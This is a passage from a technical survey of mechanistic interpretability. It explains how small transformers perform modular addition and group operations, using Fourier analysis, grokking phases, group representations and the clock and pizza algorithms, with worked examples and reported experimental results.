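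Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) compared looped and ordinary transformers in *Inside the Loop*. The models received the arrows of a 16-node ring in shuffled order and had to follow a given number of them from a starting node. One model looped a block of four layers eight times, and the other had 32 separate layers. The looped model learned the task in all five training runs at the learning rate chosen for it. The ordinary model learned it in none of its runs at that rate, but in four of five at a lower rate.

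The two models solved it differently. On eight-step problems, probes could read successive nodes from the looped model, roughly one per loop. In the ordinary model, even on four-step problems, nearly all the nodes became readable only from about layer 25. Sesodia and colleagues copied the looped model's state from one run into another that had a different starting node, and the model completed the first run's path. But when the copied state came from a different ring, only one of five trained models combined the two paths as a step-by-step algorithm should.

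A repeated rule can perform different operations in different loops. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) found that a similar model sometimes advanced one node per loop and sometimes two. They froze its weights and trained linear maps to adjust the state before an extra loop. With one map, the model advanced one node with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 48.2% without it. With another, it advanced two nodes with 98.2% accuracy. The state therefore helps select the operation, much as a preceding "not" changes how a GRU treats "good".

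There is less evidence from large looped models. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gave Huginn a prompt about the capital of the country famous for sushi. "Tokyo" was readable from the model's state by the second or third loop and remained readable through the last of the 16 loops. This shows that the later loops preserved the answer, but not how the first few computed it.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Ouro to track a letter as it passed from person to person. When a trained map adjusted its state, Ouro answered 251 of 256 eight-step questions correctly. Without the map, it answered none correctly. Copying only the attention patterns of 16 heads from the runs with the map into runs without it raised the number of correct answers to 248. These results show how Ouro selects information in one artificial task after fine-tuning. Nobody seems to have a comparable account of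 the algorithms that Huginn or Ouro uses on ordinary text.

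## Fourier analysis of a transformer that adds modulo 113

Fourier analysis requires a task that can be described well with waves. The network need not repeat one rule, as it must for fixed-point analysis. Researchers have used Fourier analysis to explain in unusual detail how one small transformer adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113.

### Why addition suits waves

In addition modulo n, numbers wrap around after n − 1, like the hours on a clock. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12. Likewise, 3 + 5 = 1 modulo 7.

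The discrete Fourier transform rewrites any list of n numbers, f(0) to f(n − 1), as a sum of waves. For odd n,

f(x) = A₀ + Σₖ [Aₖ cos(2πkx/n) + Bₖ sin(2πkx/n)]

where k runs from 1 to (n − 1)/2. The frequency k is the number of full cycles that the wave completes as x goes from 0 to n. A₀ is the average of the list, and the other coefficients are

Aₖ = (2/n) Σₓ f(x) cos(2πkx/n)

Bₖ = (2/n) Σₓ f(x) sin(2πkx/n)

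The Fourier transform is a change of basis that turns n numbers into n coefficients, and we can recover either set from the other. We can write any list of numbers, even random ones, as a sum of waves, so doing this with a network's weights is informative only if a few waves are enough.

Waves suit modular addition because of what happens to them when we add b to x. Writing w for 2πk/n, we have

cos(w(x + b)) = cos(wb)cos(wx) − sin(wb)sin(wx)

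sin(w(x + b)) = sin(wb)cos(wx) + cos(wb)sin(wx)

If we plot (cos wx, sin wx) as a point on a circle, adding b to x rotates the point by the angle wb without changing the frequency. Adding n turns the point through exactly k full circles, back to where it started, so the rotation also accounts for wrapping. The condition that the operation preserves each frequency depends only on the task, so a researcher can check it before training anything. Multiplication does not meet this condition, because multiplying x by b turns a wave of one frequency into a wave of another, and *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) uses a different set of waves for that task.

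### An algorithm made of rotations

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that their transformer adds a and b by rotation. It does the following for each of a few frequencies:

1. The embedding (the transformer's lookup table for tokens) supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and MLP parts combine these into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)).
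3. The output weights give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

The logit for c is a weighted sum of these scores over the frequencies. The last step only multiplies by fixed numbers, cos(wc) and sin(wc), so a matrix can do it. The middle step is harder because it multiplies waves in a by waves in b.

We can work through 3 + 5 modulo 7 with k = 1, where each unit is a turn of 360/7 = 51.4 degrees. The number 3 is at 154.3 degrees, with coordinates (−0.90, 0.43), and 5 is at 257.1 degrees, with coordinates (−0.22, −0.97). The addition formulas give

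cos(w(3 + 5)) = (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) ≈ 0.62

sin(w(3 + 5)) = (0.43)(−0.22) + (−0.90)(−0.97) ≈ 0.78

These are the coordinates of the point at 51.4 degrees, which represents the number 1. The table shows the score of every possible answer at each of the three frequencies available modulo 7.

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
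| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| k = 3 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Any single frequency gives the right answer the highest score, but a wrong answer scores 0.62. The close wrong answers differ from one frequency to another, so adding the scores across frequencies separates the right answer from all the others.

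Modulo 113, a single frequency barely separates the right answer, which scores 1, from the highest-scoring wrong answers. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full circle. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99, so adding the two scores rules it out. Five frequencies are enough for a comfortable gap. With equal weights on the five that the transformer uses, the right answer would score 5, and the highest-scoring wrong answers, which are off by 16, would score about 2.6.

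### How the transformer was tested

The transformer has one layer, with four attention heads, 512 MLP neurons and a residual stream of 128 numbers at each position. It receives three tokens (a, b and an equals sign) and outputs its answer at the last position. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. They used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step.

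The loss, which measures performance, is the average of −ln(probability the network gives to the right answer). Giving each of the 113 answers equal probability results in a loss of ln 113, or about 4.7. The trained network's test loss was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

The first evidence was periodic structure throughout the network. Each coordinate of the embedding is a list of 113 numbers, one for each input, so the researchers could apply the Fourier transform to every coordinate and add up the sizes by frequency. An arbitrary lookup table would spread over all 56 frequencies, but the embedding had substantial size at only six. Later parts of the network made significant use of five of these (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which are its key frequencies. The attention patterns and the activations of MLP neurons also rose and fell periodically as the inputs a and b changed.

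But a plot of a neuron's activation against a and b is a kind of tuning curve, and some of the processor's transistors had clear tuning curves without any relevant role. Nanda and colleagues therefore examined the weights, multiplying the matrices that lead from the MLP neurons to the logits. If the network uses the proposed algorithm, the combined matrix should contain only a sine and a cosine direction for each key frequency, ten directions in all. The remainder was less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. Each direction gives a weighted sum of neuron activations, which should be proportional to cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)). The predicted wave explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of each sum's variance.

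They also fitted the formula

logit(c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

to the network's output. It has five adjustable numbers, one α for each key frequency, and it explained 95% of the variance in more than 1.4 million logits. When they used the formula's values in place of the network's own logits, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The 5% of variance that the formula misses therefore seems to be noise that slightly hurts the network.

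Some of the products come from the attention heads. In each head, the share of attention that goes to a rather than b is roughly ½ plus a wave in a minus the same wave in b. This form explained at least 97.9% of the variance in every head. The head multiplies these shares by value vectors, which also contain waves, so its output can include products such as cos(wa)cos(wb). Two of the four heads produce products this way. The other two have opposite attention patterns and nearly the same values, so the patterns cancel and the pair only makes the embedded waves larger.

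Most MLP neurons also depend mainly on one frequency. For 433 of the 512, a quadratic expression in the sines and cosines of a single key frequency explained over 85% of the variance in activation. The output weights of each of these neurons use the same frequency as its activation. For example, the 44 neurons assigned to frequency 14 affect the logits almost entirely through waves of frequency 14. The neuron basis is therefore meaningful here, although one needs the Fourier transform to see which neurons share a frequency.

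### Removing frequencies instead of neurons

The final line of evidence came from replacing or removing parts of the computation.

| Change | Loss |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with their single-frequency expressions | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the parts of those expressions that depend on a + b | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
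| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP's output | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions from the MLP's output | 5.27 |

Without the ten directions, the network did slightly worse than guessing uniformly. Removing any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss substantially, while removing any one of the other 51 did not raise it. Removing all the Fourier components outside the key frequencies, well over 95% of the total, lowered the loss, but only slightly because the network was already almost perfect.

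These tests are lesion studies, the same method that gave misleading results on the processor. But Nanda and colleagues removed frequencies instead of physical parts, and they had a hypothesis about what each frequency does. The hypothesis predicted which removals would hurt performance, and the harmless removals served as controls.

Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same algorithm with three or four key frequencies each, though the frequencies differed between networks. Removing a network's key frequencies raised its loss to between 6.5 and 11, while removing all the other frequencies lowered it in every case. Networks with two layers and networks trained with other prime moduli also used versions of the algorithm.

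The cosine formula fit some networks less well. One network trained on 80% of the pairs had only two key frequencies, and the formula explained 63.9% of the variance in its logits. Some networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, used eight or nine frequencies, and the formula explained 71% to 74% of the variance. These networks were still about 99.6% accurate, so high accuracy does not guarantee that the formula describes a network well.

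### Memorising first and generalising later

The transformer soon answered every training pair correctly but failed on the test pairs. Its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. Alethea Power and others had reported this delayed jump in 2022 and named it grokking.

Nanda and colleagues used the key frequencies to study what happened before the jump. They saved the network at many points in training and calculated two new losses for each saved copy. The restricted loss measures performance with only the key frequencies left in the logits, so it falls when the addition algorithm starts to work. The excluded loss measures performance on the training pairs with the key frequencies removed, so it rises when the network stops relying on memorized answers.

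| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

The addition algorithm therefore grew gradually over thousands of epochs in which the test loss hardly changed. Test performance jumped during cleanup, the phase when weight decay removed the memorised solution. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the analysis to other mathematical groups, describes that solution as noise that hampers the general algorithm until cleanup.

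Further experiments support this account. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, grokking did not occur and the excluded loss did not rise. When trained on at least 60% of the pairs, the network generalised immediately, probably because memorising so many pairs requires larger weights than learning to add.

Calculating the two losses requires knowing the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues identified by examining the finished network, so they could explain the jump only afterwards. To avoid needing the key frequencies, they suggest calculating the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the largest, but they had no way to predict when a jump would come.

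He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found a similar sequence in a simpler network that adds modulo 23, with some differences. Several frequencies grow within each neuron even during memorisation, so the memorised solution is already a mix of waves. Weight decay then prunes the weaker frequencies while the strongest keeps growing. Their network also learned early in training that order does not matter, since it got a test pair right if the training set contained the same two numbers in the opposite order.

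Grokking isn't essential to learning to add with waves. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) studied sums of two to five numbers and found that the delay before generalization became less pronounced with more inputs.

### Why training produces waves

A network could solve modular addition without using just a few waves, so why training arrives at them still needs explaining. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation based on the margin in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*. For one pair of inputs, the margin is the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit of any wrong answer. A network's margin is the smallest of these values over all pairs. Larger weights can always increase it, so it is more useful to compare networks whose weights have the same total size. An earlier theorem shows that as a penalty on weights approaches zero,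 the best networks under that penalty approach the largest possible margin.

Morwani and colleagues studied networks without attention, in which every neuron squares its input:

logits = Σᵢ (uᵢ[a] + vᵢ[b])² wᵢ

Here uᵢ and vᵢ list the input weights for neuron i, with one entry for each number, and wᵢ lists its output weights. Squaring the sum produces the term 2uᵢ[a]vᵢ[b], so the network computes products of waves directly.

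They proved that in any such network with the maximum margin, each neuron uses a single frequency. Its three lists are waves of that frequency, and the phase of the output wave (its horizontal shift) equals the sum of the phases of the two input waves. They first showed that a neuron's contribution to the average margin is a sum over frequencies, in which each term multiplies the sizes of the three waves at that frequency. The sum of the squared weights is limited. If we ignore constant factors and set that limit to 1, a neuron with one frequency can give each wave a size of 1/√3, for a product of (1/√3)³ ≈ 0.19. A neuron that divides its weights equally between two frequencies gets 2 × (1/√6)³ ≈ 0.14, so it is best to concentrate on one frequency.

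The theorem requires at least 4(p − 1) neurons, training on every pair, and an unusual measure of weight size that adds up the cubes of the neurons' sizes. Networks trained with ReLU neurons and an ordinary weight penalty came close to the prediction, with about 90% of a typical neuron's power in one frequency. The theorem therefore gives a good reason for single-frequency neurons. But it also implies that the best network uses all 56 frequencies available modulo 113, so it doesn't explain why the transformer used only five.

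It also describes the best possible network without showing that training will reach it. In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) followed training in networks that square their inputs, start with very small weights and train on every pair of numbers. Each number enters as a shifted copy of one fixed pattern. Their theory predicts that the network learns the pattern's strongest frequency first, then the next strongest, with a sudden drop in loss each time. They tested this modulo 20 with a pattern made of three waves of strength 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned the waves in that order.

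The transformer instead receives each number as a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, which contains every frequency at equal strength. The theory therefore cannot predict which frequencies the transformer will learn first.

He and colleagues attribute the choice to chance. In their network, every neuron starts with a random mixture of all the frequencies. For one frequency in one neuron, let α be the size of the wave in the input weights and β its size in the output weights. Let D be the difference between twice the input phase and the output phase. Early in training,

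dα/dt ≈ 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt ≈ pα² cos D

Waves grow faster when they are larger or their phases are closer to alignment. Training also pushes D towards zero, which speeds up growth. A frequency that starts with a small advantage in size or alignment soon outgrows the others in the same neuron. At this stage, reducing the loss is nearly equivalent to increasing the average margin, so this account agrees with that of Morwani and colleagues.

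The proofs again assume neurons that square their input, tiny starting weights and training on every pair. He and colleagues tested whether squaring is a reasonable substitute for ReLU by changing the activation function after training. A network trained with ReLU stayed 100% accurate with x² or the absolute value of x, but its accuracy fell to about 4%, which is chance modulo 23, with x or x³. The network seems to depend only on the part of the function that treats positive and negative inputs alike.

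This work also shows why many neurons have to share a frequency. A single neuron adds the useful term cos(w(a + b − c)) to the logits, but also adds unwanted terms that depend on its phase. When the phases of neurons that share a frequency are spread evenly around the circle, most of the unwanted terms cancel. If all frequencies are equally represented, the logits peak at a + b, with two false peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the false peaks would be at 6 and 3.

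All three theories of modular addition concern networks with one hidden layer and no attention. They make single-frequency neurons unsurprising, but they don't explain why the transformer uses only five frequencies.

### The MLP as numerical integration

Nanda and colleagues identified the waves that enter and leave the MLP, but not how its ReLU neurons turn the input waves into the output waves. ReLU does not multiply or square anything, so the trigonometric formulas alone cannot explain this step. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains it for a simpler kind of transformer that adds modulo 59 and always attends equally to both inputs.

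With equal attention, the MLP receives the average of the two points on each circle. The first coordinate of the average is

½(cos wa + cos wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2)

and the second has a sine in place of the last cosine. The average therefore points along half the required angle, w(a + b)/2, or directly opposite. The MLP has to double that angle. The factor that depends on a − b makes the signal weaker for some pairs, and it is the mark of a rival to the algorithm in the modulo-113 network.

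Each neuron in a frequency group has its own phase φ. Apart from the factor just mentioned, it computes ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) and adds this amount, multiplied by cos(wc + 2φ), to the logit for c. Yip and colleagues noticed that adding up many such neurons approximates an integral with a known value:

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

The integral runs over the full circle, from −π to π, and equals the score that the algorithm needs, up to a constant. Each neuron acts as one rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve. The neuron's phase determines the rectangle's position and height, and the size of the neuron's weights determines the width. This interpretation also explains why each neuron's output phase is twice its input phase, a pattern that He and colleagues also found.

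In the network they studied most closely, the rectangles differed from the exact integral by only 3% to 5% on average, depending on the frequency. As a harder test, Yip and colleagues tried to prove an upper limit on the MLP's error from its weights alone, without running every input, which should be possible if the explanation is right. They proved limits of 48% to 70%, where anything below 100% counts as informative. These limits hold for all inputs but are more than ten times as large as the actual errors. They attribute the gap to their incomplete understanding of how errors in neighbouring parts of the curve cancel.

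Yip and colleagues repeated the analysis on 150 more networks. Of the 151 networks, 100 had the same main frequency in the input and output weights of every neuron, apart from neurons whose largest component was a constant. Within those 100, the measured errors were below 10% for 295 of 358 combinations of network and frequency. The integral therefore describes most of these networks well. They did not apply the integral to the modulo-113 transformer, whose attention varies with the input and already supplies some of the products.

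## Which transform suits which task, and what it leaves undecided

The result of a Fourier analysis depends on the choice of waves. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers to multiply modulo 97 and applied the transform that had worked for addition. Networks that add had relied on a few frequencies, but the multiplying networks used all of them about equally, so the transform did not simplify their weights. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Huu Danh Nguyen reordered the numbers before applying the transform and found only four key frequencies in a transformer that multiplies modulo 113.

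### Multiplying by adding exponents

The new order comes from the discrete logarithm. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run through every number except zero:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The next power, 3⁶, is 1 again, so the exponents wrap around modulo 6. A number's discrete logarithm is its exponent in this table. To multiply 2 by 4, we add their exponents, which are also 2 and 4, and get 6, which is 0 modulo 6. The number with exponent 0 is 1, which matches 2 × 4 = 8 ≡ 1 modulo 7. Multiplying nonzero numbers modulo 7 is therefore equivalent to adding their discrete logarithms modulo 6. Zero has no logarithm and needs separate treatment.

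The same is true of any prime p, where the exponents add modulo p − 1. Nguyen left out zero and trained a transformer on 30% of the pairs, using the same design as the modulo-113 adder, then analysed the trained weights in both orders.

| Measurement | Ordinary order | Discrete-log order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gini coefficient of the embedding's frequencies | 0.071 | 0.579 |
| Key frequencies | 0 | 4 |
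| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |
| Average share of a neuron's energy at its strongest frequency | 5.4% | 92.5% |

The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is 0 if all frequency components are the same size and close to 1 if a single component makes up nearly all of the total.

A flat spectrum in the ordinary order is what we should expect from such a network. Take the sine and cosine of one frequency in the logarithm as a pair. Multiplying every number by b adds a constant to the logarithms, which rotates the pair but leaves its total size at each ordinary frequency unchanged. The same multiplication also moves each ordinary frequency to another one, and with a suitable b it can move any frequency to any other. All the sizes must therefore be equal. (Nguyen's ordinary waves had a period of 112, whereas this argument needs 113, but the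 correct period would have given a flat spectrum too.)

The task determines the order of the 112 numbers, apart from the choice of base for the logarithm modulo 113. This matters because someone free to try every possible order could probably make almost any network look simple. There are 48 possible bases, but changing the base only renames the frequencies.

There was also reason to expect this result before training. The transformer receives each number as an arbitrary token, and its lookup table starts with random values, so the usual order of the numbers does not affect training. With zero excluded, multiplying modulo 113 is the same learning problem as adding modulo 112. This fits a finding in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) that multiplication modulo 97 is no harder to learn than addition once the regularisation is tuned.

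Furuta and colleagues themselves found evidence of a shared algorithm. They trained a transformer to add, froze everything except its tables for input and output tokens, and retrained those tables for multiplication. With a small training set, the network learned multiplication faster this way than from scratch, and transfer from multiplication to addition was also faster. Transferring only the input table made learning harder. This is what we would expect if the two tasks share an algorithm and differ in how the input table arranges the numbers. The test isn't very reliable, though, because a frozen subtraction network did not even help with relearning subtraction.

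Doshi, He and colleagues had already reordered weights by discrete logarithm before Nguyen did, in *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024). They set the weights of a multiplying network by hand, giving each neuron a single frequency in the logarithm, and found that the neurons of networks trained modulo 97 were periodic in the same way. Their solution spreads many frequencies across the neurons, while Nguyen's transformer needed only four. *The Discrete-Log Clock* wrongly lists them among those who saw a dense spectrum because they used the ordinary transform.

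Nguyen's study is small and reports no ablations, so its evidence about how the transformer combines the waves is weaker than the evidence for the adder. Follow-up runs on ten primes had four to seven key frequencies each. Modulo 113, about 80% of random starts led to the same mechanism, and the paper does not describe the others.

Some tasks may have no suitable renaming. Doshi and colleagues conjecture that networks reliably learn a formula in a and b if it has the form h(g₁(a) + g₂(b)), meaning it can be computed by renaming the inputs, adding them and renaming the result. Multiplication has this form, and so does (a + b)². In their experiments, networks did much worse on formulas without this form, though nobody has proved the conjecture. Furuta and colleagues' transformers learned (a + b)² from 30% of the pairs but needed 80% for a² + ab + b², where the waves had no clear pattern.

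### From waves to matrices

Addition modulo n and multiplication without zero are both groups. A group is a set with an associative way to combine any two elements, an element that changes nothing, and an inverse for every element. In both of these groups the order of the inputs does not matter, and waves suit every finite group with this property. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) gives the example of a network that adds two remainders at once, one modulo 3 and one modulo 5. Each neuron ended up with a single frequency, which in this case is a pair of numbers.

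There are 120 ways to shuffle five objects, and doing one shuffle after another gives the same result as a single shuffle. The order can matter. Swapping the objects in places 1 and 2 and then those in places 2 and 3 gives a different result from doing the swaps in the opposite order. We can therefore represent shuffles with matrices, because the order in which we multiply them matters, but not with rotations of a circle, which give the same result in either order.

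A representation ρ gives every element of a group a matrix, such that

ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab)

For addition modulo n, ρ(a) can be the matrix that rotates a point by the angle wa. Its entries are the familiar waves cos(wa), sin(wa) and −sin(wa). An irreducible representation is one that we cannot break down into smaller ones acting separately. The shuffles of five objects have seven of these, with matrices of size 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. Together the matrices have 1 + 1 + 16 + 16 + 25 + 25 + 36 = 120 entries, as many as there are shuffles. The group's Fourier transform expresses any list of 120 numbers, one for each shuffle, as a weighted sum of these entries.

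Two of the seven representations matter most here. The sign representation assigns each shuffle a single number, +1 if it is made of an even number of swaps and −1 otherwise. The standard representation treats a shuffle as a rearrangement of five coordinates. Their sum never changes, so we can drop the direction in which all five are equal, leaving 4×4 matrices.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that networks combine group elements in three steps:

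1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Score each possible answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹).

The trace is largest when c = ab, because the product is then the identity matrix. In modular addition the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the modulo-113 adder's algorithm is a special case.

They tested this on shuffles of five objects, using a network with 128 hidden neurons. The traces for the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variance in its logits. In the neurons for the standard representation, only 11.3% of the variance came from ρ(ab), but removing that part raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 from guessing uniformly. Removing the parts that depended on a or b alone made no difference.

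These removals are good evidence that the network depends on the information in ρ(ab). They do not show that it gets this information by multiplying matrices, and Chughtai and colleagues did not fully explain how ReLU neurons could multiply them.

### The dispute over shuffles

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on the same task in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and came to a different conclusion. Their explanation uses subgroups, which are smaller groups inside a group. For example, the 24 of the 120 shuffles that leave the object in place 5 where it is form a subgroup, because combining any two of them gives one of the same 24. Combining every shuffle in a subgroup with one fixed shuffle produces a coset, such as the 24 shuffles that move the object in place 5 to place 2.

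Suppose ab means doing shuffle b first, then shuffle a. If b moves the object in place 5 to place i, and a moves the object in place j to place 1, then ab moves the object in place 5 to place 1 only if i = j. A neuron can test whether i = j by adding two numbers, one for each input.

| Place (i or j) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number added for b, which depends on i | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
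| Number added for a, which depends on j | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The sum is zero exactly when i = j. If it is positive, the neuron is active and the network can rule out the move from 5 to 1. ReLU turns a negative sum into zero, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect it. There are 25 combinations of starting and final place, and knowing which of them occur identifies the shuffle.

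For each neuron, Stander and colleagues searched all 156 subgroups for one whose cosets matched the neuron's values. The vast majority of neurons were almost exactly constant on the cosets of some subgroup. They also predicted that replacing ReLU with the absolute value would improve the network by keeping the negative sums. Across 128 networks, the average loss fell from 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.7 × 10⁻¹³. Reversing the signs for both inputs changed nothing, while reversing them for only one lowered accuracy to zero.

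They could not find any matrix multiplication except in the sign representation, where it is just multiplying two numbers. They also noted that a function that is constant on cosets often involves only a few representations, so their account predicts much of the evidence for the rival account.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both earlier accounts of the neurons were correct but incomplete. Every matrix in the standard representation rearranges the same five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. With four objects instead of five, the points are the corners of a tetrahedron in ordinary space. For each input, a neuron measures how far one of the moved points lies along a fixed direction. The point can land in only five places, so the neuron's response takes at most five values, one for each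 coset. The response is also a weighted sum of the matrix entries, as the representation account requires.

In formulas, a neuron for the points u and v and the direction d has the activation

ReLU(u · ρ(a)d − d · ρ(b)v)

and multiplies it by −u · ρ(c)v to get its contribution to the logit for c. There is such a neuron for each of the 25 pairs of points. At the right answer, the pairs that would lower the logit most have an activation of zero, so the right answer escapes the largest penalties. The total depends only on how c differs from ab, which means that the circuit works for all inputs if it works for one.

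This also explained why networks learn the standard representation more often than another one of the same size, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. The other representation needs at least ten points instead of five, and so 100 neurons instead of 25.

Wu and colleagues then tested the explanations with a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They used an explanation to build an idealised version of the network and calculated the margin by which the correct answer's logit exceeds the others in it. They also proved a limit on how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones. On any input where the margin exceeds this limit, the real network must be right.

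For 45% of 100 networks, the explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, and the check took on average about a third of the time needed to try every input. For roughly half, it guaranteed nothing, and inspection showed that many of these networks did not fit the explanation. Some lacked neurons for certain pairs of points, perhaps because they approximate the sum as some adders approximate an integral. The coset account guaranteed nothing for any network. This is only limited evidence against it, because a proof can fail through overly cautious steps even if the explanation behind it is partly right.

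The interventions of Stander and colleagues are weaker evidence for the coset account than they first seemed. Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that the account could not describe and found effects in the same direction. The account's specific predictions came true, but other mechanisms would have led to the same outcomes.

### The clock and the pizza

Researchers who agree on a network's Fourier components can still disagree about its algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two transformers that add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other always gave both inputs equal attention. Both placed the numbers on circles, but they seemed to use the circles differently.

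The network with ordinary attention appeared to add the angles of a and b, as the modulo-113 adder does. Zhong and colleagues called this the clock algorithm. On a clock face, 9 + 5, 3 + 11 and 2 + 0 all give 2 o'clock.

The other network appeared to use what they called the pizza algorithm:

1. Place a and b on the circle.
2. Take the point halfway between them, which is usually inside the circle.
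3. Find which line through the centre this point lies on.

The midpoint of 9 and 5 lies toward 7 o'clock, and the midpoints of 3 and 11 and of 2 and 0 lie toward 1 o'clock. These directions are opposite, so all three midpoints are on a single line, as is the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 2 on the clock. Each sum has its own line, and the region closest to that line is a pair of opposite slices, which explains the name.

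The network then has to double the angle of the halfway point, like the adders that Yip and colleagues studied. Absolute values can do this approximately, because

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

and two ReLU neurons can produce an absolute value. The networks themselves use a more complicated version. For one frequency, the two algorithms give these logits:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

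The extra factor is the distance of the halfway point from the centre. It is zero when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, as with 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 on a clock face. Both halfway points are then at the centre, so the algorithm needs other frequencies to distinguish the two sums. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles, the pizza network reached 91.4% and the clock network 100%.

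The two main measurements for telling the algorithms apart are gradient symmetry and distance irrelevance. Gradient symmetry compares how small changes to the vectors for a and b affect a logit. If the network begins by averaging the two vectors, the effects should be the same. Distance irrelevance is low if the right answer's logit depends mainly on a − b.

| Measurement | Network with equal attention | Network with ordinary attention |
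| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient symmetry | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

In the network with equal attention, keeping one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula about 75%. This is strong evidence that the network uses the pizza algorithm. The evidence that the other network uses the clock algorithm is less direct, because its asymmetric gradients rule out a simple pizza algorithm but don't establish any particular alternative.

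Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with mixtures of learned and equal attention. As the share of learned attention rose, the measurements switched fairly sharply from pizza-like to clock-like, and wider networks switched only at a higher share. But only about a third of the one-layer transformers that learned the task had clearly circular embeddings. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and nobody has explained those arrangements in similar detail.

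### An approximate Chinese remainder theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clock and pizza are two versions of one algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. Under that theorem, if n is a product of numbers with no common factors, the remainders left when an answer is divided by each of those numbers determine the answer modulo n. For example, if an answer modulo 91 (7 × 13) leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it must be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists.

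A prime such as 59 has no factors to use, so McCracken and colleagues replace exact lists with approximate ones. Modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 has the same value at every multiple of 6, and these multiples form a coset. Modulo 67, which is prime, the same frequency gives 1 at 0, 0.98 at 12 and 0.89 at 30, so the wave is still high near the first few multiples of 6. McCracken and colleagues call the set of numbers where the wave is high an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer down to one of these sets, and with enough frequencies only the right answer belongs to all of them.

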